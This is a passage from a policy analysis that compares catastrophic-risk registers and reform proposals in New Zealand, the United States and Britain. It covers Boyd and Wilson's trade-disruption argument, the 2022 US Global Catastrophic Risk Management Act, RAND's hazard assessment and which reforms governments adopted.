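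Neither sum is a sensible budget, because New Zealand cannot eliminate the risk of nuclear war by itself, and the 0.1% was only an illustration. Boyd and Wilson did not claim to know the right moral position. They wanted the government to find out what New Zealanders think, through surveys, citizens' juries and *hui* (Māori assemblies), before it chose a discount rate.

By 2023 Boyd and Wilson had a simpler argument. They estimated that several existential risks do more expected harm than all the usual entries on a register, even over a single year and counting only people alive today. A government could therefore take these risks seriously without valuing future generations. Boyd and Wilson worried that talk of the far future might keep the risks off the agenda. This argument suits a risk register better, because its readers mostly want to protect people now living, but it still rests on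 probabilities that nobody can check. A 0.1% annual chance of extinction means about 5,300 expected deaths a year in New Zealand, more than double the number for the severe pandemic. A 0.01% chance means 530, about a quarter of the pandemic's number.

### A country without imports

New Zealand would have advantages in a global catastrophe. It is remote, grows plenty of food and has renewable energy, and in 2020 its border controls delayed the spread of Covid-19. Boyd and Wilson (2025) argue in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* that its greatest weakness is its dependence on trade. In a 2023 project on how New Zealand could survive a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, they concluded that the main danger was a long breakdown in trade, together with a nuclear winter that would reduce harvests.

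If tankers stopped arriving, New Zealand's farms would run short of diesel for their machinery. Fertiliser, seed and spare parts would also become scarce. The country normally exports food, but it might then struggle to harvest it and move it to its own cities. Colder weather would make this worse, because farmers would probably have to work more land, and burn more fuel, to grow the same amount.

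Boyd and Wilson describe how the same situation could follow from volcanic ash covering ports in South-East Asia, an electricity failure that disables satellite navigation and shipping, or a nuclear conflict over Taiwan. A severe pandemic could also cause it if foreign ports had too few healthy workers to load ships. New Zealand would then want to keep people out while letting cargo in, so its isolation plan would need a way to unload ships without spreading infection.

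Registers tend to miss such cases because governments start from an event and assess what it would damage at home. New Zealand's entry for armed conflict concentrates on wars the government decides to commit its own forces to. A nuclear war between other countries might involve no New Zealand troops and still be the worst disaster in the country's history. The entry for volcanic activity likewise describes ash, lava and mudflows, which endanger people near the volcano.

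Boyd and Wilson called conflict the most conspicuous omission from New Zealand's approach to risk. The published register now weakens that claim, because it has an entry for "major trade disruption" that covers lost access to critical imports and lists armed conflict and pandemics as possible causes. Their scenario belongs under this entry, but the entry is broad enough to include both a dispute over market access and several years without diesel. The Treasury, the foreign ministry and the Ministry for Primary Industries jointly coordinate work on trade disruption, while the business ministry coordinates work on energy, so keeping tractors running could easily end up as no agency's responsibility.

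Planning for isolation also avoids much of the argument over whether governments should prepare for particular disasters or for any disaster. Officials can work out how much diesel the country's farms need in a year without knowing why shipping stopped, though they have to decide how long it might be interrupted. A stockpile could cover a few months, but an interruption of several years would require locally made fuel and a different way of farming.

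The 2025 article places this argument within a much wider theory. Boyd and Wilson use a list of fourteen long-term stresses from the Cascade Institute, a research centre, including great-power rivalry, economic inequality and chemical pollution. In their model, a sudden event tips systems that are already under stress into a crisis that spreads. Large disasters may well develop this way, but a register that tried to cover all fourteen stresses would describe most of the world's problems without ranking them. The trade argument is more useful to officials because it leads to a quantity they can measure.

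### What they ask the government to do

Boyd and Wilson want the national risk assessment to cover large nuclear wars, eruptions that cool the climate, engineered pandemics and failures of advanced artificial intelligence. They say taking such risks seriously is now standard practice in comparable countries, and mention the British register. That overstates British practice, since several of these risks have no entry in the UK's public register.

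They also want experts and the public to examine the assumptions behind the assessment first, then the estimates, and only then decide on priorities. The 2023 paper proposed a free online tool for this. In 2026 Boyd and Wilson also asked for a public list of possible protective measures, so that citizens could debate which measures to fund as well as which risks to worry about.

Their main institutional proposal, made in 2021 after comparing eight possible homes for the work, was an independent parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks. The commissioner would work with a select committee and be modelled on New Zealand's parliamentary commissioner for the environment. A team inside DPMC would be closer to power, but they feared that ministers could use it for political ends. The office of the chief science adviser had started a series of reports on risk, but the series ended when the adviser,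 Peter Gluckman, left and the government changed. Gluckman preferred to give the job to the auditor-general. That office is independent and already exists, but Boyd and Wilson thought extreme risks would get too little attention there. They admitted that a government could ignore a commissioner, and thought this sometimes happened to the environmental one.

By 2025 Boyd and Wilson were asking for either a commissioner or a chief risk officer, and in 2026 they described either as a "third line of defence". But in Ord's British plan the chief risk officer was the second line, and the third had to be outside government. By that standard, a commissioner who answers to Parliament could be the third line, but a risk officer who answers to ministers could not. In a survey that Boyd and Wilson conducted with John Kerr, 56 to 63% of New Zealanders supported institutional reforms of this general kind.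 It is easy to support a new office in a survey, but the result suggests the idea would not be unpopular.

Boyd and Wilson's most demanding request is for a law that defines basic needs, including water, food, energy, transport and communications, and requires their provision "indefinitely during global catastrophe". The country would build a minimal "Plan B" for each, with local biofuels, dispersed food production, ships to link the two main islands and backup communications. They also want minimum fuel reserves for farming and transport. No law can guarantee supplies after a nuclear war, so the duty would work better as a requirement to prepare and test plans. Boyd and Wilson suggest paying for the measures through borrowing, carbon charges and taxes on products such as tobacco and alcohol, but they do not estimate the cost in the article.

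Boyd and Wilson see Australia as New Zealand's obvious partner, and suggest cooperating on vaccine manufacturing, shipping and access to resources. They claim that the risks missing from registers may do far more expected harm each year than conventional hazards, and in support they cite a 2025 paper that compares global catastrophic risks with Australia's traditional hazards. The paper extends their argument to a second country, but it is not independent support because Boyd co-wrote it with three other researchers. The two countries may also face different import problems, so a shared plan would have to establish what each could supply to the other in a crisis.

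### How far the government moved

New Zealand law requires the heads of government departments to publish a long-term insights briefing every three years, independently of ministers. The August 2025 draft on hazards was one of these briefings. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025), in *New government document on hazards*, welcomed its call to act before disasters happen but objected that it neglected artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear winter and very large volcanic eruptions. Boyd and Wilson also sent officials a formal submission.

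The final version addressed some of these objections. It has a new passage on eruptions as large as Tambora's, which officials expect once or twice in a thousand years and which could disrupt supply chains worldwide. It also includes the whole register in an annex. Officials added a paragraph suggesting "deliberative democracy" for hard questions, citing a citizens' assembly on Auckland's water supply as an example. They also proposed backup infrastructure, including dispersed food production, local energy generation and resilient shipping between the islands. Boyd and Wilson use nearly the same examples, which their 2023 project had already covered, so officials may well have taken them from that work.

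But the briefing discusses only six hazards and deliberately leaves out all 11 security threats, so it excludes war and the misuse of technology, from which Boyd and Wilson expect much of the danger. During the 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, they also noticed that the briefing covers batteries and solar power but mentions liquid fuel only in the annex. Their 2023 project had ranked a full risk assessment as the country's most urgent need and a new national fuel plan as the second.

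The grades below are as of November 2026.

| Request | What the government did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a detailed risk register | Published the risks, descriptions and responsible agencies, without likelihoods or scenarios | Adapted |
| Assess global catastrophic and existential risks explicitly | Described a Tambora-sized eruption in the briefing, with no separate entry in the register | Acknowledged |
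| Explain the horizon, discount rate and choice of scenario | No response found | Unanswered |
| Involve the public and experts in judging risks | Suggested citizens' assemblies as one option | Acknowledged |
| Create a parliamentary commissioner or chief risk officer | No response found | Unanswered |
| Guarantee basic needs and build backup systems | Added basic needs to the definition of resilience and suggested backup infrastructure | Acknowledged |
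| Plan for a long loss of trade | Listed major trade disruption as a national risk, without a public scenario | Acknowledged |
| Publish a list of possible protective measures | No response found | Unanswered |

Three of the four "acknowledged" grades are based mainly on the briefing, which is not government policy and does not commit ministers to anything. According to DPMC, the Environment Select Committee examined it in February 2026. Boyd and Wilson called the final version "substantially better" than the draft, and a comparison of the two supports that judgement on the eruption, the register and public participation.

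New Zealand's register, unlike Britain's, has an entry for disruption from emerging technologies. The entry names artificial intelligence and the malicious use of biotechnology, and makes DPMC responsible for coordination. However, it is too broad to serve as a planning scenario. It also covers quantum computing and communication networks, and its examples do not include loss of control of an AI system.

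The final briefing also made "planning and preparing for catastrophic risks" one of three priorities for the following year, and that priority could lead to more than the briefing itself. Yet in DPMC's *National Risk and Resilience Framework* (2026), a one-page summary from June, DPMC itself drives the work, coordinates the response to crises and assures ministers that the system is sound. The boards that oversee it are made up of officials. The commissioner Boyd and Wilson propose would be the first person in the system with a duty to tell Parliament when those assurances were wrong.

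## United States proposals, the 2022 catastrophic-risk law and the plan for a national register

Unlike Britain and New Zealand, the United States requires its government by law to assess global catastrophic risks separately. Congress created this duty in December 2022 through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of the annual defence authorisation. In 2025 President Trump also ordered officials to compile a National Risk Register. The two projects have different purposes, and the White House has so far kept them separate.

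### What the law requires

The Act is in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which the Cambridge researchers wanted in a British glossary. Officials can apply it without deciding what kind of future humanity should have. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress set no minimum death toll, so officials have to judge how much harm meets this definition.

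The Act defines a "threat" more loosely, to include any danger that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, so a long national blackout would probably count. Congress gave as examples severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. The last of these covers artificial intelligence and engineered biology, although the Act names neither.

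The secretary of homeland security has to write the report with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs federal disaster response. They must work with senior officials from across the government, including the national security adviser, the Treasury, NASA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years. Among other things, each report has to contain:

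- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- analyses of the most worrying threats, with estimates where these are "reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years

The American list's thirty-year horizon is six times the longest in the UK register and twice what the House of Lords committee requested in 2021. Britain's nearest equivalent, the chronic risks analysis, gives no likelihoods. The American list has no minimum likelihood, so officials can't leave out asteroids for being too rare. But its ten-year cycle is far too slow for technology. A department that reported on AI at the end of 2023 would have no duty to do so again until the end of 2033.

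The Act also requires officials to add a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe to each of the federal government's main emergency plans. They must assume that the disaster has destroyed or shut down several layers of infrastructure and left state and local governments largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise can't help much. These assumptions suit a global catastrophe much better than those in British plans that count on help from unaffected regions, and they don't depend on predicting its cause.

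According to the U.S. Code, FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding it to the plans, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But Congress set no deadline for the strategy itself, so officials could put off all three steps indefinitely without missing a deadline. Congress also gave the secretary no new powers except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

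### What Congress took out of the bill

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the original bill in June 2022. It required only one assessment. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which Peters chaired, described an amended version in its report *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). This version had the ten-year cycle and was stronger than the eventual law in several ways.

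| Subject | Bill the Senate committee approved | Law that Congress passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president, with a new interagency committee | The secretary of homeland security, with FEMA and other agencies |
| Continuity of government | A report on whether existing plans are adequate for each risk | No such report |
| Openness | An unclassified assessment and a public strategy | No such requirement |
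| Intelligence agencies | The director of national intelligence on the committee | Not on the list of officials to involve |

The change in responsibility probably matters most. A president can order the Pentagon and the health department to contribute, while a secretary of homeland security mostly has to ask. Ord and colleagues wanted a British Chief Risk Officer for much the same reason. Leaving the director of national intelligence off the list is also odd, since the assessment has to cover nuclear war and deliberate attacks, though the secretary may still invite anyone useful.

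The committee reprinted the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, which gave no figure for the cost of carrying out the bill. An assessment and an exercise are cheap by federal standards, but acting on the results would be expensive, and Congress provided no money for that in the Act.

### Who asked for it

The public evidence links the law much more firmly to its sponsors than to any research group. In August 2022, two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, urged Congress to pass the bill in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security* (Carson and Rogers, 2022). Carson had also been under secretary of the Army, and Rogers had chaired the House intelligence committee. They called both the risk assessment and the reviews of continuity plans "critical steps", but they got only one of the two.

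The Senate committee cited the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks, for examples of current dangers. It cited the National Intelligence Council, a US government body, on the difficulty of preparing for rare events. The committee used both as background sources, which does not mean that either body asked for a law.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, had worked on a similar idea several years earlier. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) wanted to combine several lines of research in an analysis that would help with practical decisions. The law similarly requires one estimate of the total risk. The institute's Rumtin Sepasspour has also proposed an all-hazards policy, under which governments prepare in ways that help whatever the cause of a catastrophe. The Act's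 strategy for civilians takes a similar approach. But the committee did not cite the institute, and these similarities are weak evidence that the institute influenced the law.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* made the financial case for preparing. It put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at over $16 trillion and cited a White House estimate that $65 billion would help prevent the next pandemic. On those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of an equally costly pandemic by about 0.4 percentage points. This is a good argument for spending on prevention, but a weaker argument for the Act because it did not fund any prevention.

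### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND, an American policy institute, runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the hazards named in the Act, with AI and synthetic biology as the emerging technologies. Pielke (2024) wrote in *Global Existential Risks* on 13 November that the department had published the assessment two weeks earlier, about ten months after the legal deadline for the first report.

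RAND's study is not quite the report that Congress required. Willis and colleagues described it as useful for FEMA's response to the Act and said it did not necessarily reflect the department's views. Their list of tasks taken from the law leaves out the cumulative estimate for the next 30 years. The secretary could have sent Congress that estimate separately.

The researchers reviewed unclassified studies of six hazards. For each, they asked how the danger could develop, what harm it could do, what might reduce it and how good the evidence was. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They thought a death toll alone was a poor test of catastrophe, because cancer kills about 10 million people a year, enough to meet one common threshold,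 without civilisation collapsing.

Willis and colleagues also counted slow harms, assessing the gradual spread of AI into critical infrastructure in the same way as an asteroid strike. This avoids the gap between Britain's register, which covers acute risks, and its separate analysis of chronic risks.

Their summary gives these results:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Trend over ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
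| Asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years for an object 3 km wide | Steady or falling | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Steady or falling | Good on regional effects, limited on timing and global effects |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
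| Nuclear war | From negligible to more than 80% this century | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered diseases |
| Artificial intelligence | No figure | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little |

Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing, mainly because of human activity. They identified four influences on it: technological change, the strength of international cooperation, failures of human development that make societies unstable, and how the hazards affect one another.

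A supervolcanic eruption has an annual chance of about 6.7 in 100,000. That would put it in the lowest likelihood band of the 2017 UK register, but it is nearly seven times the threshold for inclusion, so rarity alone does not justify leaving it out.

The climate estimate is much lower than those British reformers used. Ord wanted officials to account for a roughly 5% chance of more than six degrees of warming, whereas Willis and colleagues put the chance of exceeding even four degrees below 1%. Different assumptions about emissions and dates may explain some of the gap, but it is large enough that a government would need to know which estimate its advisers had used before comparing climate change with other risks.

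### Why RAND did not rank the risks by probability

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. For several of the hazards, there is too little evidence to estimate a probability, and the researchers doubted that asking experts in a structured way would help much with very new dangers. They also thought the six hazards arise so differently that ranking them by a single number would hide more than it showed. They warned that low confidence in an estimate does not mean the event is unlikely.

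Their own figures show how hard a total would be to calculate. Over 30 years, the chance of a 3 km asteroid strike is about three in a million, and the chance of a supervolcanic eruption is about 0.2%. If the chance of nuclear war were 80% over a century, the highest published estimate, and the same every year, it would be about 38% over 30 years. The lowest estimate would put it close to zero. The total for these three risks therefore depends almost entirely on the nuclear estimate used, and pandemics and AI would still have to be added. The nuclear estimates also include wars that would not cause a global catastrophe.

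Congress had asked for "expert estimates" and an account of their uncertainty, so a very wide range would have met its request. The range would also have shown legislators that if the total risk is high, most of it comes from human decisions and almost none from asteroids. Experts have since given figures even for AI, as in the 2026 survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Such figures may be poor, but officials who have to divide a budget will use some estimate anyway, and an explicit one is easier to challenge.

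RAND's method is better for choosing what to do about a danger than for deciding how much to spend on it. For each hazard, the researchers looked for ways to prevent the event, stop it from leading to disaster, limit the damage or speed up recovery. Early detection might allow someone to deflect an asteroid, for instance, but nobody has a credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption. Whatever the exact probability of an eruption, money for supervolcanoes would have to go to monitoring, evacuation and supplies for the survivors.

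Willis and colleagues were similarly cautious about ethics. They described the dispute over how much future generations should count, including the objection that concern for the far future can become a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", and tried to design an assessment that people on either side could accept. That is sensible for a government study, but whoever sets the budget still has to decide how much weight to give future generations.

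### How RAND handled pandemics and AI

RAND separates causes of pandemics that the UK register combines. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for judging the risk from a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen. The evidence is therefore weakest for the causes that most worry reformers. The lack of a frequency estimate is harder to defend for natural pandemics, because historical records make one feasible. New Zealand's officials, for example, estimate that a highly infectious and deadly pandemic occurs once in 200 years.

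The researchers thought AI's most serious consequences would come from worsening other catastrophes, including nuclear war and pandemics, and from destabilising governments, economies and infrastructure. They also thought humans might lose control over their own future. They called the likelihood "deeply uncertain", partly because it depends on decisions people have yet to make. The possible measures they listed included human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring AI systems after release, keeping the ability to withdraw them, and pausing development until safety rules were in place.

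The weakest part covers what to do once an AI emergency has begun. In their table of possible measures, Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the ways it could cause a disaster were too uncertain. Yet a government can prepare for some of the consequences without knowing the cause, and the Act's strategy for civilians is based on that assumption. RAND's European arm began to address this omission the following year with its proposals on loss of control.

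One of the study's recommendations has a similar problem. It says governments should develop plans for a risk once "adequate evidence" supports the assessment, which is reasonable for asteroids, but for AI and engineered diseases the best evidence might be the disaster itself. The researchers partly addressed this by also recommending more research and planning methods that can cope with unavoidable uncertainty.

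### The order for a National Risk Register

The White House's *Executive Order 14239—Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) is mainly about moving responsibility for emergencies from Washington to states, local governments and individuals. One paragraph instructs the national security adviser to coordinate a National Risk Register within 240 days, or by 13 November 2025. Officials must review it at least every four years.

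The register has a narrower subject than the 2022 Act. It is to identify and quantify "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure, related systems, and their users". Since nearly everyone uses infrastructure, officials could include a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, but the order does not require them to. Taken literally, the wording also leaves out accidents, such as a laboratory leak or an AI agent unintentionally disrupting a payment system, because they are neither natural nor malign. Congress avoided this gap in 2022 by referring to threats that were "intentional or accidental".

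The order is stronger than the British system in one way. The White House wants the register's figures to inform federal budget priorities, intelligence work and investment by states and companies, and it gave the director of the budget office a role in developing the register. A register that influenced the budget would be more useful than a longer one that everyone could ignore.

The order also required a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days. The strategy came out a year late, on 23 June 2026, according to the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026). The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) still described "implementation of a National Risk Register" as a future plan, seven months after the register's deadline. No public edition of the register seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The order does not require publication,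 so officials may have an unpublished version, but companies and states could hardly use it to guide their investments.

### Realistic and extreme scenarios

The strategy makes it less likely that the register will cover global catastrophes. The White House wants officials to quantify risk using "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Excluding speculative scenarios is reasonable, because planners can waste a great deal of money on threats with no evidence behind them. But an extreme scenario need not be speculative. For example, supervolcanoes have erupted before, and geologists can estimate how often they erupt.

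Suppose, for illustration, that such an eruption would kill three million Americans. If one occurs every 15,000 years on average, the expected toll is 200 deaths a year, which officials could compare with the toll from hurricanes or wildfires. Whether that justified any spending would depend on what the money could achieve, which officials would not consider if they had already excluded the eruption as too extreme.

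A rule favouring risks that are easier to quantify could also skew the register towards dangers that are steady or falling and leave out those that are probably growing. Willis and colleagues could estimate the frequency of asteroid strikes fairly well but gave no figure for AI or engineered pandemics.

The White House has also turned against all-hazards planning, which it says "has reached the limit of its utility". It prefers to identify the most important risks and direct investment towards them. The House of Lords committee of 2021 wanted nearly the opposite, with more preparations that would help in any emergency. Willis and colleagues, working for the US government, thought their approach could support all-hazards strategies. The American position is reasonable for choosing which power lines to strengthen, but less convincing for catastrophes, because their causes are the hardest to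 predict.

The president's order changes policy but applies only so far as the law allows, so the 2022 Act's duty to prepare a strategy for civilians remains. The White House mentioned neither the Act nor RAND's assessment in the order or the resilience strategy. The strategy treats AI mainly as a technology to develop and does not name pandemics or nuclear war. In it, the White House does promise to simplify plans for "catastrophic incidents" and test them in exercises, which officials could combine with the exercise the Act requires.

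The strategy gives reformers a good argument for including global catastrophes in the register, because the White House wants the federal government to concentrate on events that no state can manage alone. A nuclear war or a pandemic that kills a tenth of the population is a clearer example than any hurricane, and a state governor could do little to prevent either.

### Legal duties and performance

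The table has separate grades for what Congress or the president required officials to do and what officials have done. The requests come from the Senate committee's version of the bill, except the last, which appears in both the British and New Zealand packages.

| Request | Legal duty | Performance by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess global catastrophic risks separately | Adopted in the Act | Adapted: the department published RAND's study of six hazards |
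| Put the president and an interagency committee in charge | Adapted: the secretary of homeland security coordinates | No duty to grade |
| Review continuity plans for each risk | Declined: Congress dropped it | No duty to grade |
| Make the assessment unclassified | Declined: Congress dropped it | Adapted: RAND's study is public |
| Write a strategy for civilians and test it | Adopted, with no deadline for the strategy | Not graded |
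| Cover global catastrophic risks in a national register | Adapted: the president ordered a register of risks to infrastructure | Acknowledged: the register was still a plan in June 2026 |

The first row shows the value and the limits of a legal duty. Congress got a public study of dangers that the British and New Zealand registers barely cover, and the department probably would not have commissioned it without the Act. But the study was late and less complete than the law required. The Act contains no penalty for either fault, so Congress would have to press the department through hearings or its budget.

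The Act should nevertheless last longer than the order, because a future president could cancel the register without Congress, but only Congress can repeal the duty to assess catastrophic risks. Congress could also shorten the ten-year cycle to four years, to match the register's reviews, so that officials would have a recent assessment of the largest risks each time they revised the register.

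## How the proposals compare and how much credit they can claim

The British, New Zealand and American packages overlap a good deal. All recommend that governments assess extreme risks explicitly and make someone near the top responsible for the work. They differ more over how far ahead to look, who should check the results and how much of the reasoning to publish.

In the table, "not graded" means that a request was too vague to check or was part of a larger one. The last column covers the Senate's bill and the Act that resulted from it.

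| Request | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Cambridge researchers | Lords committee of 2021 | Boyd and Wilson | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate category | None in 2021 | Define global catastrophic and existential risks: unanswered | Short list of the worst risks: adapted | Assess these risks explicitly: acknowledged | Separate assessment: adopted in law, adapted in practice |
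| Horizon of ten years or more | None in 2021 | "Well beyond two years": not graded | 15 years for some risks: adapted | No set length | 30 years: not graded |
| Artificial intelligence | Track progress: adopted | Track progress: unanswered | None | Include in the assessment: not graded | Include emerging technologies: not graded |
| Engineered biology | One responsible body: adapted | One responsible body: unanswered | Renew the biological security strategy: not graded | Include in the assessment: not graded | Include emerging technologies: not graded |
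| Vulnerability assessment | Rate each risk: adapted | Borrow the method from business: not graded | Second matrix: adapted | Plan for a long loss of trade: acknowledged | Review continuity plans: declined |
| Central risk officer | Chief Risk Officer: adapted | Same post: unanswered | Officer heading an independent office: declined | Commissioner or risk officer: unanswered | President in charge, with a committee: adapted |
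| Independent institute | Extreme risks institute: declined | Independent review body: not graded | Same office as above: declined | Same request as above: unanswered | None |
| Published reasoning | Annual reviews with indicators: adapted | Explain plans after 2030: unanswered | Publish most of the NSRA: adopted | Explain horizon, discount rate and scenarios: unanswered | Unclassified assessment: declined in law, adapted in practice |
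| Dedicated money | £8.3 million a year: not graded | No sum | Spending target: acknowledged | Taxes and borrowing, no sum: not graded | None in the Act |

The Cambridge column looks much worse than the Lords column partly because the government has to answer a select committee point by point, but can reply to a whole consultation with a short summary.

### Where the packages disagree

Most of these proposals start from hazards such as pandemics or asteroids. The Cambridge three-step classification starts from the systems people need to survive, and Boyd and Wilson's best argument starts from a country that has lost its imports. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the NSRA's method, takes a similar view. It argues that impact and preparedness should drive decisions, because nobody can confidently estimate the likelihood of every risk, and proposes testing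 a matrix that plots impact against preparedness.

Whether a register should list individual hazards or only estimate their consequences depends on what the government wants to use it for. A government needs an entry for each hazard if it wants to prevent them, but only an estimate of the food shortage if it wants to plan how to feed people afterwards. Reformers who worry mainly about extinction therefore have more reason to defend the list of hazards than those who worry about blackouts.

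Ord and colleagues and the Lords committee wanted to repair the existing register, whereas Congress ordered a separate assessment. A separate study can look thirty years ahead and include asteroids without disturbing planners' ranking of floods and storms. But officials can ignore it, as the White House seems to have done when it ordered a national register without mentioning the study. Reforming the existing register has the opposite weakness, because an extreme risk reaches planners only if it passes the rules that previously kept it out. Britain's treatment of chronic risks suggests a compromise, since departments have to show how the separate analysis of those risks affects their entries in the main register. None of the proposals would extend that duty to extreme risks. Ord's proposed institute comes closest, because it would have sent its findings to a Chief Risk Officer responsible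 for acting on them.

The Americans gave the work to an existing department, while the British and New Zealand reformers mostly wanted a new body that ministers did not control. Sir Oliver Letwin, the former Cabinet minister, suggested creating one through a national resilience Act, modelled on the Climate Change Act and its committee. Lord Harris read his proposal to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. A law would make such a body hard to abolish, but the American assessment was late and incomplete even though a law required it. Existing auditors have staff and Parliament's attention, but they are less suited to finding dangers that nobody has planned for. The case for a new institution is strongest if many such dangers remain, which is hard to know in advance.

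The proposals are closer on expert judgement and public deliberation than they first appear. The Academy wanted outside experts to take part at every stage of the NSRA, to reduce groupthink. Boyd and Wilson wanted experts and the public to examine the assumptions before anyone ranked the risks, and Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens to approve the resulting policies. Secrecy obstructs all of them, because citizens' assemblies and most academics can't debate scenarios they haven't seen. The Academy asked the government to review the security classification of the NSRA and its parts, which would help both experts and the public.

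### Four tests of influence

A government may do what a think tank asked for reasons of its own. Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

- **Timing:** the request came before the decision, early enough for officials to use it.
- **Wording:** the change shares something distinctive with the request, such as an unusual number or structure.
- **Official citation:** a government document names the group or its work as a source.
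- **Rival causes:** no other event or adviser explains the change equally well.

A group whose proposal came after the decision deserves no credit for it. A missing citation matters less, because civil servants often use an idea without recording where they found it. Matching wording is the most useful evidence when the request was unusual. For instance, a government that adopts three lines of defence did not necessarily get the idea from Ord, because the model is standard in business and the Institute for Government, another think tank, also recommended a version of it.

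### Who lengthened the horizon

The Cabinet Office had decided to assess some risks over up to five years by 17 March 2022, when it replied to the Lords committee. The committee had recommended a longer period three months earlier. The Cambridge centre's companion briefing had also asked for one, and the Academy had been reviewing the method since January 2021. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed a figure only in December 2022, after officials had finished the new assessment.

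Of these groups, only the Lords committee asked for five years. None of the Academy's 13 recommendations gives a figure, but its engineers warned that a short period may leave too little time to build defences and that a long one can blur who is responsible for acting. An official looking for a compromise could have reached five years from that warning. The 2017 register had also already used five years, and Lord Harris recalled that the government once made full assessments that looked five and 20 years ahead.

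The Cabinet Office printed the committee's recommendation and answered it, but presented the longer horizon as part of its own review of the method, to which several hundred people and organisations had contributed. The committee therefore passes the tests of timing and wording, and partly passes the test of citation, but the internal review remains a plausible rival explanation. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge passes only the test of timing. After the Lords report came out, the centre noted, without claiming influence, that a longer horizon and a Chief Risk Officer had both featured in recent reports by its researchers and others.

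Citations can miss influence that passes through other people. The Lords committee credited Letwin on the need for an independent body and Harris on the short horizon, and both men endorsed Ord and colleagues' plan in print. But the committee finished questioning witnesses in June 2021, the month the plan came out, so Letwin and Harris had probably formed their views before it appeared.

The committee and the Academy were not independent of each other either. Jim Hall and Kristen MacAskill, whom the committee cited on vulnerability, both sat on the expert group that guided the Academy's review. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than if different people had advised them.

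### Who separated chronic risks

The separate treatment of chronic risks has a much clearer source. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that the NSRA concentrate on acute risks and that officials assess chronic ones "through a separate but linked process". In its March 2022 reply, the Cabinet Office promised to address chronic risks separately, with a method designed for them. The UK Government (2025) confirmed in its reply to the Covid-19 Inquiry that it had changed the NSRA in response to the Academy's review.

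The Academy passes the first three tests, though outsiders can't tell whether the engineers or the officials thought of the idea first. Civil servants had helped with the review, and the Academy published its recommendations after the Cabinet Office's reply.

The existential-risk groups can claim almost no credit for this change. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggested a possible separate register nine months after the Cabinet Office announced its decision. The Lords committee had asked for a longer assessment of chronic risks, but not for a different process.

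Another university, Sheffield, has a reasonable claim to credit. Its *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) says a review led by Sheffield professor Joan Cordiner fed into the new assessment and register. The university has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's account supports it.

### Who got the red team

Ord and colleagues asked for a dedicated red team in 2021, when the government had already made red-teaming a priority. Officials first used one in 2026, and the long delay makes a direct link to the proposal unlikely. The first Covid Inquiry report came out in between and is another possible cause. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the government promised in its reply to strengthen red-teaming at the centre of government but did not mention bringing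 in teams from outside.

The Inquiry better explains why the team appeared when it did. The think tank may have helped keep the idea under discussion, and Cambridge researchers repeated it later in 2021, but neither can point to a citation.

### Cambridge's own claim

British universities described their effect on the world in case studies for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise that helps to decide their funding. In one of these, *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge claims that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has had "a significant effect on UK and international policy".

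The best-supported claim concerns the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers. A 2018 paper by a Cambridge student and her colleagues recommended such a group. The centre's researchers then created it with parliamentarians and ran its secretariat for the first year. The timing and wording fit the claim, and no other cause is needed to explain the group's creation, because the people claiming credit did the work themselves. But all-party groups have no official powers, so the example is good evidence of access to Parliament but weak evidence of an effect on the government.

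The university also says that the centre inspired a campaign for a Future Generations Bill. Lord Bird, who led the campaign, confirmed that it would not have started without the centre's work. However, a bill does not change policy until Parliament passes it.

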